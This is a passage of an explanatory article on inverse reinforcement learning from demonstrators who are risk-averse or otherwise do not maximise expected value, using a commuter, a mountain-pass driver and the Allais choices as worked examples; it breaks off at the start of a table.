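# Inferring reward functions from demonstrators who do not maximise expected value

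## Background: rewards, demonstrations and decision models

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or outcome, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with the behaviour of a demonstrator (the person or agent being observed) and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Economists have studied almost the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to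 recommend better routes.

A reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour because it carries over to situations that the demonstrator never faced. And people often cannot write a good one down themselves. (What exactly is the reward for scrambling an egg?)

A person's actions depend on how they decide as well as on what they want. Someone who turns down a bet at good odds may care little about money, or may care about it a great deal and dislike risk. An observer who sees only the refusal must assume something about how the person decides before inferring what they want. That assumption is the decision model, which many authors call a behavioural model.

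### A commuter with an old bicycle

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

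Suppose a commuter owns an old bicycle that is in one of two states each morning, working or broken. If it works, the commuter can ride it, for a reward of 11, or take the bus, for a reward of 9. Riding it leads to a 20% chance that it is broken the next morning, but it never breaks on a day when the commuter takes the bus. If it is broken, the only action is to stay at home and repair it, which has a reward of 0 and always succeeds. Let γ be 0.5, so that tomorrow's reward counts half as much as today's. A real commuter would discount the future far less, but this value keeps the arithmetic short.

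A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each action. "Always ride when the bicycle works" is a policy. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards over one run. For example, four days of ride, ride, repair, ride contribute 11 + 5.5 + 0 + 1.375 = 17.875 to the return. The same policy gives a different return in a luckier week, so comparing policies means comparing distributions of returns. An expected-value maximiser compares the averages of these distributions.

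The usual tool for this is the optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. Here a working morning is worth 20 on average under the best policy and a broken one 10, and so

$$Q^*(\text{working, ride}) = 11 + 0.5\,(0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 10) = 20,$$

$$Q^*(\text{working, bus}) = 9 + 0.5 \times 20 = 19.$$

Riding is better, by 1.

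### The inverse problem

Suppose that an observer knows everything about this MDP except the three rewards, and watches the commuter. In 1998, Stuart Russell stated the general problem as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) turned this into a precise problem about MDPs. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterised the set of all reward functions under which it is optimal. This is now often called the feasible set.

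The idea behind their characterisation is simple. A policy is optimal when no other action, in any state, has a higher value than the one the policy picks. Ng and Russell attached rewards to states alone, in which case the current state's reward drops out of the comparison and, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives, the chosen action must lead to next states that are at least as good on average as those any other action leads to. For a fixed policy these values are linear in the rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality. The same thing works for the commuter, whose rewards depend on the action. Write $r$, $b$ and $c$ for the rewards of riding, the bus and repairs. Riding every working morning is optimal exactly when

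$$10r + c \ge 11b.$$

The true rewards (11, 9, 0) satisfy this, but so do (0, 0, 0), which make every policy optimal, and (9, 9, 20), which describe someone who likes the bus as much as cycling but rides because they would enjoy repairing the bicycle if it broke down. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Their remedy was a heuristic that prefers rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, although the data provide no evidence for this preference.

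Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. If $O$ is the observed behaviour and $R$ a candidate reward function, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(R \mid O) \;\propto\; P(O \mid R) \times P(R).$$

The last term, the prior, is what the observer believed beforehand, for instance that most states have a reward near zero. The middle term, the probability that someone with reward function $R$ would behave in this way, is a decision model. Without it, the observer could infer nothing about the reward from the behaviour. Methods without explicit probabilities also have a decision model; Ng and Russell's algorithm, for example, assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, given a complete optimal policy, this algorithm returns the most probable reward function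 in their own framework under one particular prior.

### Optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators

Inferences that assume exact optimality can go wrong when a demonstrator is even slightly inconsistent. If the commuter takes the bus on two mornings out of ten, no strict preference between riding and the bus explains all ten choices, so an observer who assumes optimality must conclude that the commuter values the two exactly equally. More likely, the commuter is not perfectly consistent.

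The usual way to allow for this is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Mathematicians call the right-hand side the softmax function. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better action. Choices are uniformly random at β = 0 and become optimal as β goes to infinity, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes. For the commuter, with values of 20 and 19, a β of 0.1 means riding on 52% of working mornings, a β of 1 means 73%, and a β of 5 means 99%. Only the difference between the values matters, so values of 2 and 1 would give the same percentages. The formula is also the standard assumption when developers of AI systems learn a reward function from people's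 choices between pairs of model outputs, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

The choice of β alone can determine how much an observer learns. Suppose two candidate reward functions are initially equally likely: the true one, (11, 9, 0), and (10, 10, 0), under which the values swap and the bus is better by 1. The commuter rides on eight working mornings and takes the bus on two. With β = 1, these ten choices are about 400 times as probable under the first candidate, so its probability rises to 99.8%. With β = 0.1, they are only 1.8 times as probable, and its probability rises to 65%. If the commuter is assumed to be exactly optimal, both candidates have a likelihood of zero.

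Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count maximal causal entropy as a third standard model. The demonstrator maximises average return plus a bonus for random choices, which makes plans that leave several good options open more attractive. This changes the commuter's behaviour only slightly. With a comparable amount of noise, the share of rides is 72.5% instead of 73.1%, because a breakdown now also removes the next morning's choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model makes the same predictions as the economists' version, in which people always choose what is best for them but random shocks that the observer can't see change the value of every option from day to day. If the shocks have the right distribution, no amount of behavioural data can distinguish the two models.

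The softmax form also implies that the odds between two actions do not depend on which other actions are available. Pitis (2026) takes this property as an axiom in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, but notes that it fails when actions are near-copies of each other. If the commuter gets a second, identical bus line, the formula cuts the share of rides from 73% to 58%, even though nothing about riding has changed.

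### Noise is not an attitude to risk

Pitis distinguishes two kinds of randomness in an MDP, chance and choice. Boltzmann noise is entirely randomness in choice. The chance of a breakdown affects the commuter's decision only through the average value of the next morning, 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18. The commuter would still ride on 73% of mornings if the next morning were worth 18 for certain, or if it had an 80% chance of being worth 22.5 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's mistakes are random deviations from a ranking by expected value.

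People do not generally behave like this. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik et al., 2020) gives the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the $100. If the reward is the number of dollars, no value of β reproduces this preference, because the predicted probability of choosing the sure $100 is one half at β = 0 and lower at every higher value. Lowering β makes the predicted choices more random, but people are consistently cautious.

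One response is to replace expected value with expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser passes each outcome through a utility function, which may be curved, and then averages the results. If the utility of money is its square root, the sure $100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 9.1, so taking the $100 is correct. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to the claim that it covers all rational preferences.

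When there is a single payoff at the end, an observer can build the utility curve into the reward function. If the reward is defined as the square root of the money, the cautious person maximises expected value. This can fail when rewards arrive over time. Someone who cares about the square root of their total, and collects 9 and then 16, has a utility of √25 = 5, whereas taking the root of each reward separately and adding gives 3 + 4 = 7. Because the curve applies to the sum, the observer cannot in general divide the utility into a reward for each step unless the state also records the running total.

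Demonstrators can depart from expected value in other ways too, and most of them have a literature of their own:

- They can bend outcomes, by curving the value of money or by treating a repair day as a loss against some reference point and giving losses extra weight.
- They can bend probabilities, and act on a 20% chance of a breakdown as if it were 35%.
- They can look at only part of the distribution, such as the average of the worst fifth of outcomes (the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at that level) or a quantile like the median.
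- They can hold several beliefs at once, say that the chance of a breakdown is 10%, 20% or 40%, and prepare for whichever is worst.
- They can plan with systematic errors, for instance by giving today so much weight that tomorrow's repair barely counts.

These decision models overlap. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) treats attending only to the worst possible outcome as an extreme way of weighting probabilities. The models can also be combined with random error. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) keeps the softmax formula but replaces averages with values from prospect theory, which models choices relative to reference points. Random error and attitude to risk are therefore separate parts of a decision model, and an observer can get either one wrong.

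### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Even a correct decision model and unlimited data do not fully determine the reward. Adding 5 to all three of the commuter's rewards raises every return by the same amount, so no choice changes. This assumes the process never ends; if an action can end the episode early, a bonus for every step gives the commuter a reason to prolong it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. It does change the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a fixed β, since doubling the rewards raises the share of rides from 73% to 88%. But doubling β has exactly the same effect, so the scale of the rewards cannot be inferred if β is unknown.

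Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add to the reward of every transition from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over any sequence of events, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can influence. With Φ(working) = 4 and Φ(broken) = 0, the commuter's reward for a ride becomes 9 if the bicycle survives and 7 if it does not, the reward for the bus drops to 7, and the reward for a day of repairs rises from 0 to 2. Although these rewards look very different, the values of riding and the bus are now 16 and 15, still 1 apart, so the commuter behaves exactly as before, with or without Boltzmann noise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to leave the optimal policies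 unchanged, unless one assumes more about the environment.

How much doubt remains about the reward function depends on the decision model. An optimal commuter reveals only that 10r + c is at least 11b. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1, who rides on 73% of mornings, reveals that this sum exceeds 11b by exactly 11, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how much worse the bus is. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that Boltzmann-rational behaviour, with β known, determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one further transformation. This is enough to recover how the demonstrator would rank all policies in that environment, which usually cannot be recovered from optimal behaviour.

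Skalse and Abate's further transformation moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, the commuter could get 10 for a ride that the bicycle survives and 15 for one that ends in a breakdown, instead of 11 for every ride. The average is still 11, so the commuter rides just as often. But if the bicycle gets older and breaks down after half of all rides, the average rises to 12.5 under the altered rewards and stays at 11 under the original ones. This is why Skalse and Abate find no guarantee that a recovered reward function works in a new environment. Even in the old environment, the two reward functions lead to the same choices only because the commuter judges each option by its average. When the value of the next morning is included as before, a ride is worth 21 or 16 under the original rewards, depending on whether the bicycle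 survives, and 20 either way under the altered ones. The bus is worth 19, so a commuter who judged each option by its worst fifth of outcomes would take the bus under the first reward function and ride under the second.

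## A choice between a safe and a risky route, read under six decision models

A driver can cross a range of hills by a valley road or over a pass. The valley road is slow but certain, and has a reward of 0. The pass is quicker and has a reward of 1, but on one day in ten it ices over and the driver gets stuck, for a reward of −x. An observer who knows all of this except x sees the driver take the valley road, and tries to infer how large x must be.

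Suppose the driver makes no random errors, so the choice shows that the driver values the pass no more than the valley road. Under most decision models, the choice then gives a lower bound on x, and at that bound the driver is indifferent between the two routes.

### The same refusal under each rule

An expected-value maximiser averages the rewards of the pass and compares the result with 0. Staying in the valley means that

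$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times x \le 0, \quad\text{so}\quad x \ge 9.$$

An expected-utility maximiser first passes each reward through a curve. One of the standard curves for risk aversion, according to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, is exponential utility,

$$U(c) = 1 - e^{-\alpha c},$$

where a larger α means a stronger aversion to risk. With α = 1, a reward of 1 has a utility of 0.632 and a reward of 0 has a utility of 0. The driver stays in the valley if

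$$0.9 \times 0.632 + 0.1\,(1 - e^{x}) \le 0, \quad\text{so}\quad e^{x} \ge 6.69 \quad\text{and}\quad x \ge 1.90.$$

The bound is so much lower because the utility curve is steep for losses. A loss of 1.90 reduces utility by 5.69 units, nine times what the quick crossing adds. The bound also depends on the coefficient α. It is 3.03 when α = 0.5 and 1.09 when α = 2, and it rises back towards 9 as α approaches zero.

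Cumulative prospect theory changes both the outcomes and the probabilities. In the version set out by Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which here is the valley road's reward of 0. The value of an outcome $c$ is

$$v(c) = \begin{cases} c^{0.88} & \text{if } c \ge 0,\\ -2.25\,(-c)^{0.88} & \text{if } c < 0.\end{cases}$$

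The exponent makes each further unit of gain or loss count for a little less, and the factor of 2.25 is loss aversion. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, using a weighting function of the form

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

with γ = 0.61 for gains (written $w^+$) and γ = 0.69 for losses ($w^-$). Both functions raise small probabilities and lower large ones. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is $w^+$ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w^+$ of the chance of doing better. For losses, the same calculation uses $w^-$ and starts from the worst outcome. The total value is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight. If a die pays its number in dollars when it lands on an even number, for example, the weight of winning $4 is $w^+(1/3) - w^+(1/6)$.

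The pass has one gain and one loss, so the weights are just $w^+(0.9) = 0.712$ and $w^-(0.1) = 0.170$. (They don't add up to 1, which the theory allows when a gamble mixes gains and losses.) The driver stays in the valley if

$$0.712 \times 1 - 0.170 \times 2.25\,x^{0.88} \le 0, \quad\text{so}\quad x^{0.88} \ge 1.86 \quad\text{and}\quad x \ge 2.02.$$

The parameters in this calculation are medians from 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. Brown, Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates of loss aversion and found a mean of 1.955, which moves the bound on x to 2.37. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of the other parameters from 166 papers. The average exponents are close to 0.7, and using 0.7 along with the loss aversion of 1.955 moves the bound to 2.96. The paper also found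 that the measurement method was the best predictor of a study's estimates, and that most of the variation in how people weight probabilities remained unexplained. So even an observer who is sure of prospect theory should not treat 2.02 as a universal value.

The reference point matters more than any of these parameters. Suppose that the driver counts on a quick crossing and regards a reward of 1 as normal. The valley road is then a loss of 1, and getting stuck is a loss of 1 + x. Loss aversion cancels, because nothing counts as a gain any more, and the driver stays in the valley if

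$$0.170\,(1+x)^{0.88} \ge 1, \quad\text{so}\quad x \ge 6.48.$$

Prospect theory does not specify where the reference point lies. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) cites evidence that people who adjust one option until it matches another use the fixed option as their reference point. If the observer varied the risk on the pass and kept the valley road fixed, this evidence would favour the valley road as the reference point, and hence the lower bound.

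The remaining rules look at only part of the distribution of outcomes. The τ-quantile of a random reward $R$ is the smallest value that the reward stays at or below with a probability of at least τ:

$$Q_\tau(R) = \inf\{z : P(R \le z) \ge \tau\}.$$

A quantile maximiser picks the option with the highest τ-quantile, for one fixed τ. The pass has a 10% chance of −x and a 90% chance of 1. Its 5% quantile is therefore −x, and a driver who maximises that quantile prefers the valley road whenever −x is less than 0. Under this model, the observer learns only that x is positive from the driver's choice of the valley road. The median of the pass is 1, so a driver who maximises the median would never take the valley road, even if getting stuck were fatal. No value of x makes the median model fit the choice, so the observer learns that the model is wrong, at least for this driver on this day.

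The cases switch at τ = 10%, where the answer depends on the quantile convention. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a lower and an upper quantile for discrete outcomes. At exactly 10%, the lower quantile is −x and the upper quantile is 1.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages over a worst share of outcomes instead of reading off a single point. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, define it for costs with a continuous distribution, as the average cost given that the cost is at or above its (1 − α)-quantile. For rewards, a definition that also covers discrete outcomes is the average of the quantiles up to α:

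$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q_\tau(R)\,d\tau.$$

For the pass, the worst 20% consists of the 10% chance of getting stuck and another 10% from the good days. The driver stays in the valley if

$$\frac{0.1 \times (-x) + 0.1 \times 1}{0.2} \le 0, \quad\text{so}\quad x \ge 1.$$

The good outcome has to be split in this way because applying the continuous definition directly would include every good day and give the ordinary average, with a bound of 9. A driver who uses the worst 20% acts as if the pass iced over on half of all days. For a worst share α of 10% or more, the bound is 10α − 1. This is 4 for the worst half and 9 when α is 1, where CVaR equals the expected value.

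### What an assistant does with the answer

Now suppose that an assistant plans routes for the driver. It maximises expected reward, and it takes x to be exactly at the bound. It comes to another pass with the same two outcomes but a different probability $q$ of getting stuck. The average reward is $(1-q) - qx$, so the assistant takes the pass whenever

$$q \le \frac{1}{1+x}.$$

| Decision model assumed for the driver | Smallest x | Highest risk of getting stuck that the assistant accepts |
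|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 9 | 10% |
| Exponential utility, α = 1 | 1.90 | 34% |
| Cumulative prospect theory, 1992 medians | 2.02 | 33% |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 1 | 50% |
| 5% quantile | any positive number | anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on x |
| Median | none | no answer |

Under prospect theory, the assistant would send the driver over a pass with a 30% chance of getting stuck, after watching the same driver refuse one with a 10% chance. This is right if the driver's weighting of probabilities and losses is a mistake the driver would rather not make, but it treats the driver badly if the caution is part of what they want. The assistant can't tell which is true from the choice alone.

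Doctors and health economists face this problem when they measure how bad an illness is. One standard method asks people to compare living on in a poor state of health with a gamble that gives full health with probability $p$ and immediate death otherwise. The value of $p$ at which they are indifferent reveals the utility of the poor state, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Under expected utility the answer is simply $p$. Under prospect theory, with the poor state as the reference point, Bleichrodt and colleagues derive

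$$\frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p) + \lambda\, w^-(1-p)},$$

where λ is loss aversion. For someone who answers 0.9, the 1992 medians give a utility of 0.65 instead of 0.90. Consider a treatment that cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. It looks worse than the illness under the first reading and better under the second, although the patient's own answer implies that they would refuse it.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, recommend the corrected figure when nobody can talk through the biases with the patient. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between utilities from this method and those from another that varies the sure outcome, which is some evidence that the uncorrected figures were distorted. The 2005 experiment, which tested five methods on 65 economics students, gave more limited support. Prospect theory fitted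 the answers best overall, but it improved on expected utility mainly when one option was certain. When both options were risky, the researchers found no violations of either theory. The driver's choice includes a certain option, so it is the kind for which expected utility is least reliable.

An assistant that only needs to predict what someone will do doesn't have to decide whether their caution is a mistake. Kwon and colleagues studied this case with robots that already knew the rewards and had to learn the decision model from people's choices, the reverse of the observer's task. In one study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was better on average. A fitted version of cumulative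 prospect theory predicted this much better than a Boltzmann-rational model. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red and stopping was better on average, the two models predicted equally well.

In their other task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower, and the ten who came to the laboratory built it in 75% of trials. When the robot modelled its partner as Boltzmann-rational, it reached for the cup that the unstable tower needed and often got in the way. With the fitted prospect-theory model, it reached for a more useful cup and the pair finished sooner.

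Fitting the parameters was essential here, since a robot using the 1992 medians would also have reached for the wrong cup. With those medians, the unstable tower has a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, because the weighting function gives a 20% chance of a large gain a weight of 26%.

### When a changed reward can imitate a changed model

The bounds of 9 and 1.90 look like a disagreement about how bad it is to get stuck. But if the observer rescales the exponential utility so that 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1, it becomes

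$$\tilde{R}(c) = \frac{1 - e^{-c}}{1 - e^{-1}},$$

and a reward of −1.90 turns into −5.69 / 0.632 = −9. A driver with exponential utility and x = 1.90 makes the same choices between gambles over these three outcomes as an expected-value maximiser with x = 9. In a single choice, the observer can move the curvature out of the decision model and into the reward without losing anything. An assistant that used x = 1.90 together with exponential utility would also stop at a risk of 10%. The figure of 34% comes from combining the reward from one model with the decision rule of another.

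This no longer works when rewards add up over time and the curve applies to their total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank every possible infinite sequence of states and actions in the same order by return, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. No reward function for individual steps can therefore reproduce exponential utility, or any other curved utility, of the return.

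The single crossing is an exception because it is a tree in which each branch ends in its own final state, with no further rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that in such an environment a new reward function can transform the returns in any way. But whoever writes this function needs to know the environment in detail, and the function no longer produces the same behaviour in a different environment.

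The observer can absorb loss aversion into the reward function as easily as curvature, by multiplying every loss by 2.25, provided that the reference point stays fixed. Probability weighting is harder to absorb because the factor it requires changes with the probability. If the chance of getting stuck is always 10%, a single factor is enough. The decision weights are 0.712 for getting through and 0.170 for getting stuck, a ratio of 4.18, whereas the probabilities have a ratio of 9. Multiplying all losses by a further 2.15 therefore makes an expected-value maximiser agree with the driver whatever the stakes. But the factor would have to be 4.3 at a 1% chance and 1.1 at a 50% chance.

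To show what goes wrong, this example omits the exponent of 0.88, so that value is proportional to gains and to losses, and sets x, the true loss from getting stuck, at 1.86. The observer varies the reward for a successful crossing until the driver is indifferent between the two roads. The driver is indifferent at a reward of 0.18 when the chance of getting stuck is 1%, at 1 when it is 10%, and at 4.5 when it is 50%. An observer who assumes expected value multiplies each reward by the odds of a successful crossing and infers losses of 18, 9 and 4.5 respectively, although the true loss is 1.86 in all three cases.

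An observer could still explain these three answers as maximising expected value if it supposed that a gain 4.5 times as large is worth 9 times as much to the driver. This attitude to gains is strange but possible. No curve relating the size of a gain to its worth can explain some other combinations of choices, the best known of which come from the economist Maurice Allais.

Quantile choices lie at the other extreme, because every increasing transformation of the reward leaves them unchanged. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proved that for any strictly increasing function $m$,

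$$Q_\tau(m(R)) = m(Q_\tau(R)).$$

This is because $m$ changes the numbers attached to the outcomes but not their order, so the same outcome stays at the τ-quantile. Expected utility lacks this property, since an increasing but curved transformation can reverse which of two averages is higher. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, Rostek (2010) shows that a quantile, a set of beliefs about probabilities and a ranking of the outcomes completely describe a quantile maximiser. When τ = 0, this person always picks the option with the best worst case. The rule suits outcomes that have an order but no natural distances between them, such as letter grades, and Rostek advises against it where the spread of outcomes matters.

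More data of the same kind would not help the observer on the pass infer x. As the chance of ice changes from day to day, a driver who maximises the 5% quantile takes the pass whenever that chance is below 5% and the valley road otherwise. The observer can learn the driver's quantile from these choices, but not whether x is 0.01 or 1,000. An observer who assumed expected value would confidently infer that x is 19. An assistant that maximises expected reward would accept a risk of getting stuck of up to about 99% if x were 0.01, and up to about 0.1% if x were 1,000. If the assistant instead maximised the 5% quantile, as the driver does, it would only need to know how the reward ranks the three outcomes.

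## The Allais choices: when no reward function fits expected utility

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published two questions about gambles as a challenge to expected utility theory. In their usual dollar version, one question offers a choice between

- $1 million for certain, and
- a mixed gamble, with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The other offers a choice between

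- an 11% chance of $1 million, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Both answers are easy to defend. Risking a certain fortune seems foolish, but when you will probably get nothing anyway, a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower matters little beside an extra $4 million.

Now suppose an observer assumes that the person maximises expected utility. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let nothing be worth 0 and $1 million be worth 1, and write k for the worth of $5 million. Preferring the sure million to the mixed gamble means that

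$$1 > 0.89 + 0.10k, \quad\text{so}\quad k < 1.1.$$

Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million means that

$$0.10k > 0.11, \quad\text{so}\quad k > 1.1.$$

No value of k satisfies both conditions, so the feasible set is empty. A more sharply curved utility function wouldn't help, because the argument already allows k to take any value.

The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, made the conflict easier to see by restating the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

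| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each question, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On the other eleven tickets, the choice is the same in both questions. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a preference between two options should depend only on the events in which they differ. The common answers violate this principle and also independence, the matching axiom for gambles with stated probabilities.

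An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still infer a reward function, but a poor one. The sure million beats the mixed gamble by 0.11 − 0.10k in expected utility, and the 11% chance beats the 10% chance by the same amount. A Boltzmann-rational person therefore takes the safer option with the same probability p in both questions, and gives the Allais answers with probability p(1 − p). This probability is highest at k = 1.1, where the person is indifferent between the options. The observer would conclude that $5 million is worth only 1.1 times as much as $1 million, and that the person chose at random in both questions, although both choices were firm.

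### How often people answer this way

Experiments can also test the Boltzmann noise model. Under this model, the reverse pair of answers (the mixed gamble, then the 11% chance) also has probability p(1 − p), so the two pairs should be equally common and neither should exceed 25%, even if people differ in their utilities and in how noisy they are.

With large imaginary prizes, the prediction fails badly. In an experiment John Conlisk published in 1989, 44% of 236 students gave the Allais answers and 7% gave the reverse pair. In a representative Dutch sample, the figures were 34% and 16%. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko collected these and other results from 81 experiments, but they call the paradox fragile. When the top prize in the Dutch experiment was about $28 of real money, only 19% gave the Allais answers. When Conlisk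 described his original gambles in three steps instead of as a list of probabilities, 11% gave the Allais answers and 17% gave the reverse pair.

How often people give the Allais answers also depends on the probabilities. Allais's mixed gamble moves ten tickets to the top prize and only one to nothing. In one of the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed, the risky option had a 20% chance of the top prize and a 25% chance of nothing. There, 56% of participants gave the reverse pair, which is just as inconsistent with expected utility, and 3% gave the Allais answers.

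Researchers also disagree about the role of noise in a related pair of choices, also due to Allais. People often prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so Boltzmann noise has more influence on the second choice and can make a consistent person look inconsistent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore count the effect only when the majority changes sides, which this kind of noise cannot produce. They still find the effect in 41% of 143 studies, and the reverse effect in 7%. In newer experiments with a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the effect and its reverse each occurred in 10% of cases. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024),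 in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, used a method that assumes less about the noise, and concluded that noise does not explain away either this effect or the original one.

The Allais choices are common for some gambles and rare for others, and an observer who sees them often can't attribute them to random error.

### What $5 million is worth when probabilities are weighted

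John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, which he published in 1982 under the name anticipated utility, keeps the utility function and adds a function w that weights probabilities, by the rule that cumulative prospect theory later adopted for gains. The mixed gamble is now worth

$$w(0.10)\,k + \big[w(0.99) - w(0.10)\big],$$

and the two Allais answers together require

$$\frac{w(0.11)}{w(0.10)} < k < 1 + \frac{1 - w(0.99)}{w(0.10)}.$$

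Some k fits exactly when w rises more between 99% and 100% than between 10% and 11%.

Suppose w(p) = p². Then w(0.10) is 0.01, w(0.11) is 0.0121 and w(0.99) is 0.9801, so k lies between 1.21 and 2.99. With the weighting function from the driver's choice and its parameter of 0.61 for gains, the three weights are 0.186, 0.195 and 0.912, and k lies between about 1.05 and 1.47. The ranges differ mainly because a 10% chance of $5 million has a weight of 1% under the squared function and 19% under the other. With the larger weight, $5 million can't be worth much more to the person than $1 million, or they would have taken the mixed gamble.

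Menahem Yaari's dual theory, from 1987, weights probabilities but treats the value of money as linear. Five times as much money is always worth five times as much, so k is 5, which is outside both ranges. The Allais answers are still possible if the weighting is more extreme. For example, if w(p) = p^c, c must be between about 2.3 and 16.9. Under this theory, the observer knows the reward function in advance and learns only about the weighting.

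Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, from her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For the mixed gamble this gives

$$0 + r(0.99)\,(1 - 0) + r(0.10)\,(k - 1).$$

Multiplying this out produces Quiggin's expression with r in place of w, so the squared function gives the same range for k. Buchak adds an interpretation of r, which comes up again in the dispute below.

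None of these models fits all the evidence. Under prospect theory's 1992 median estimates, the value of money rises with its 0.88th power, so $5 million is worth 4.1 times as much as $1 million. This is far above 1.47, so the model wrongly predicts that people will take the mixed gamble. Neither weighting function above can produce the reverse answers in the experiment with the 20% and 25% chances, whatever the value of k. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, varied the gambles more systematically and found regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility explains. An observer who estimates k with one of these models should therefore trust the estimate mainly for gambles like those used to fit it.

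### Should an assistant keep the weighting?

Suppose an assistant has recovered both k and the weighting function, and now chooses for the person. It should maximise the expected value of the reward function if the weighting is a mistake, but should also apply the weighting if that is part of what the person wants.

With k = 2 and no weighting, the mixed gamble is worth 0.89 + 0.20 = 1.09, so the assistant turns down the sure million that the person chose. With the squared weighting function, the gamble is worth 0.9901 and the assistant takes the million. For new gambles, the table shows how high the chance of $5 million must be before the assistant gives up a sure million for it, using one k from each range.

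| Weighting assumed for the person | k | Chance required if the weighting is a mistake | Chance required if it is a preference |
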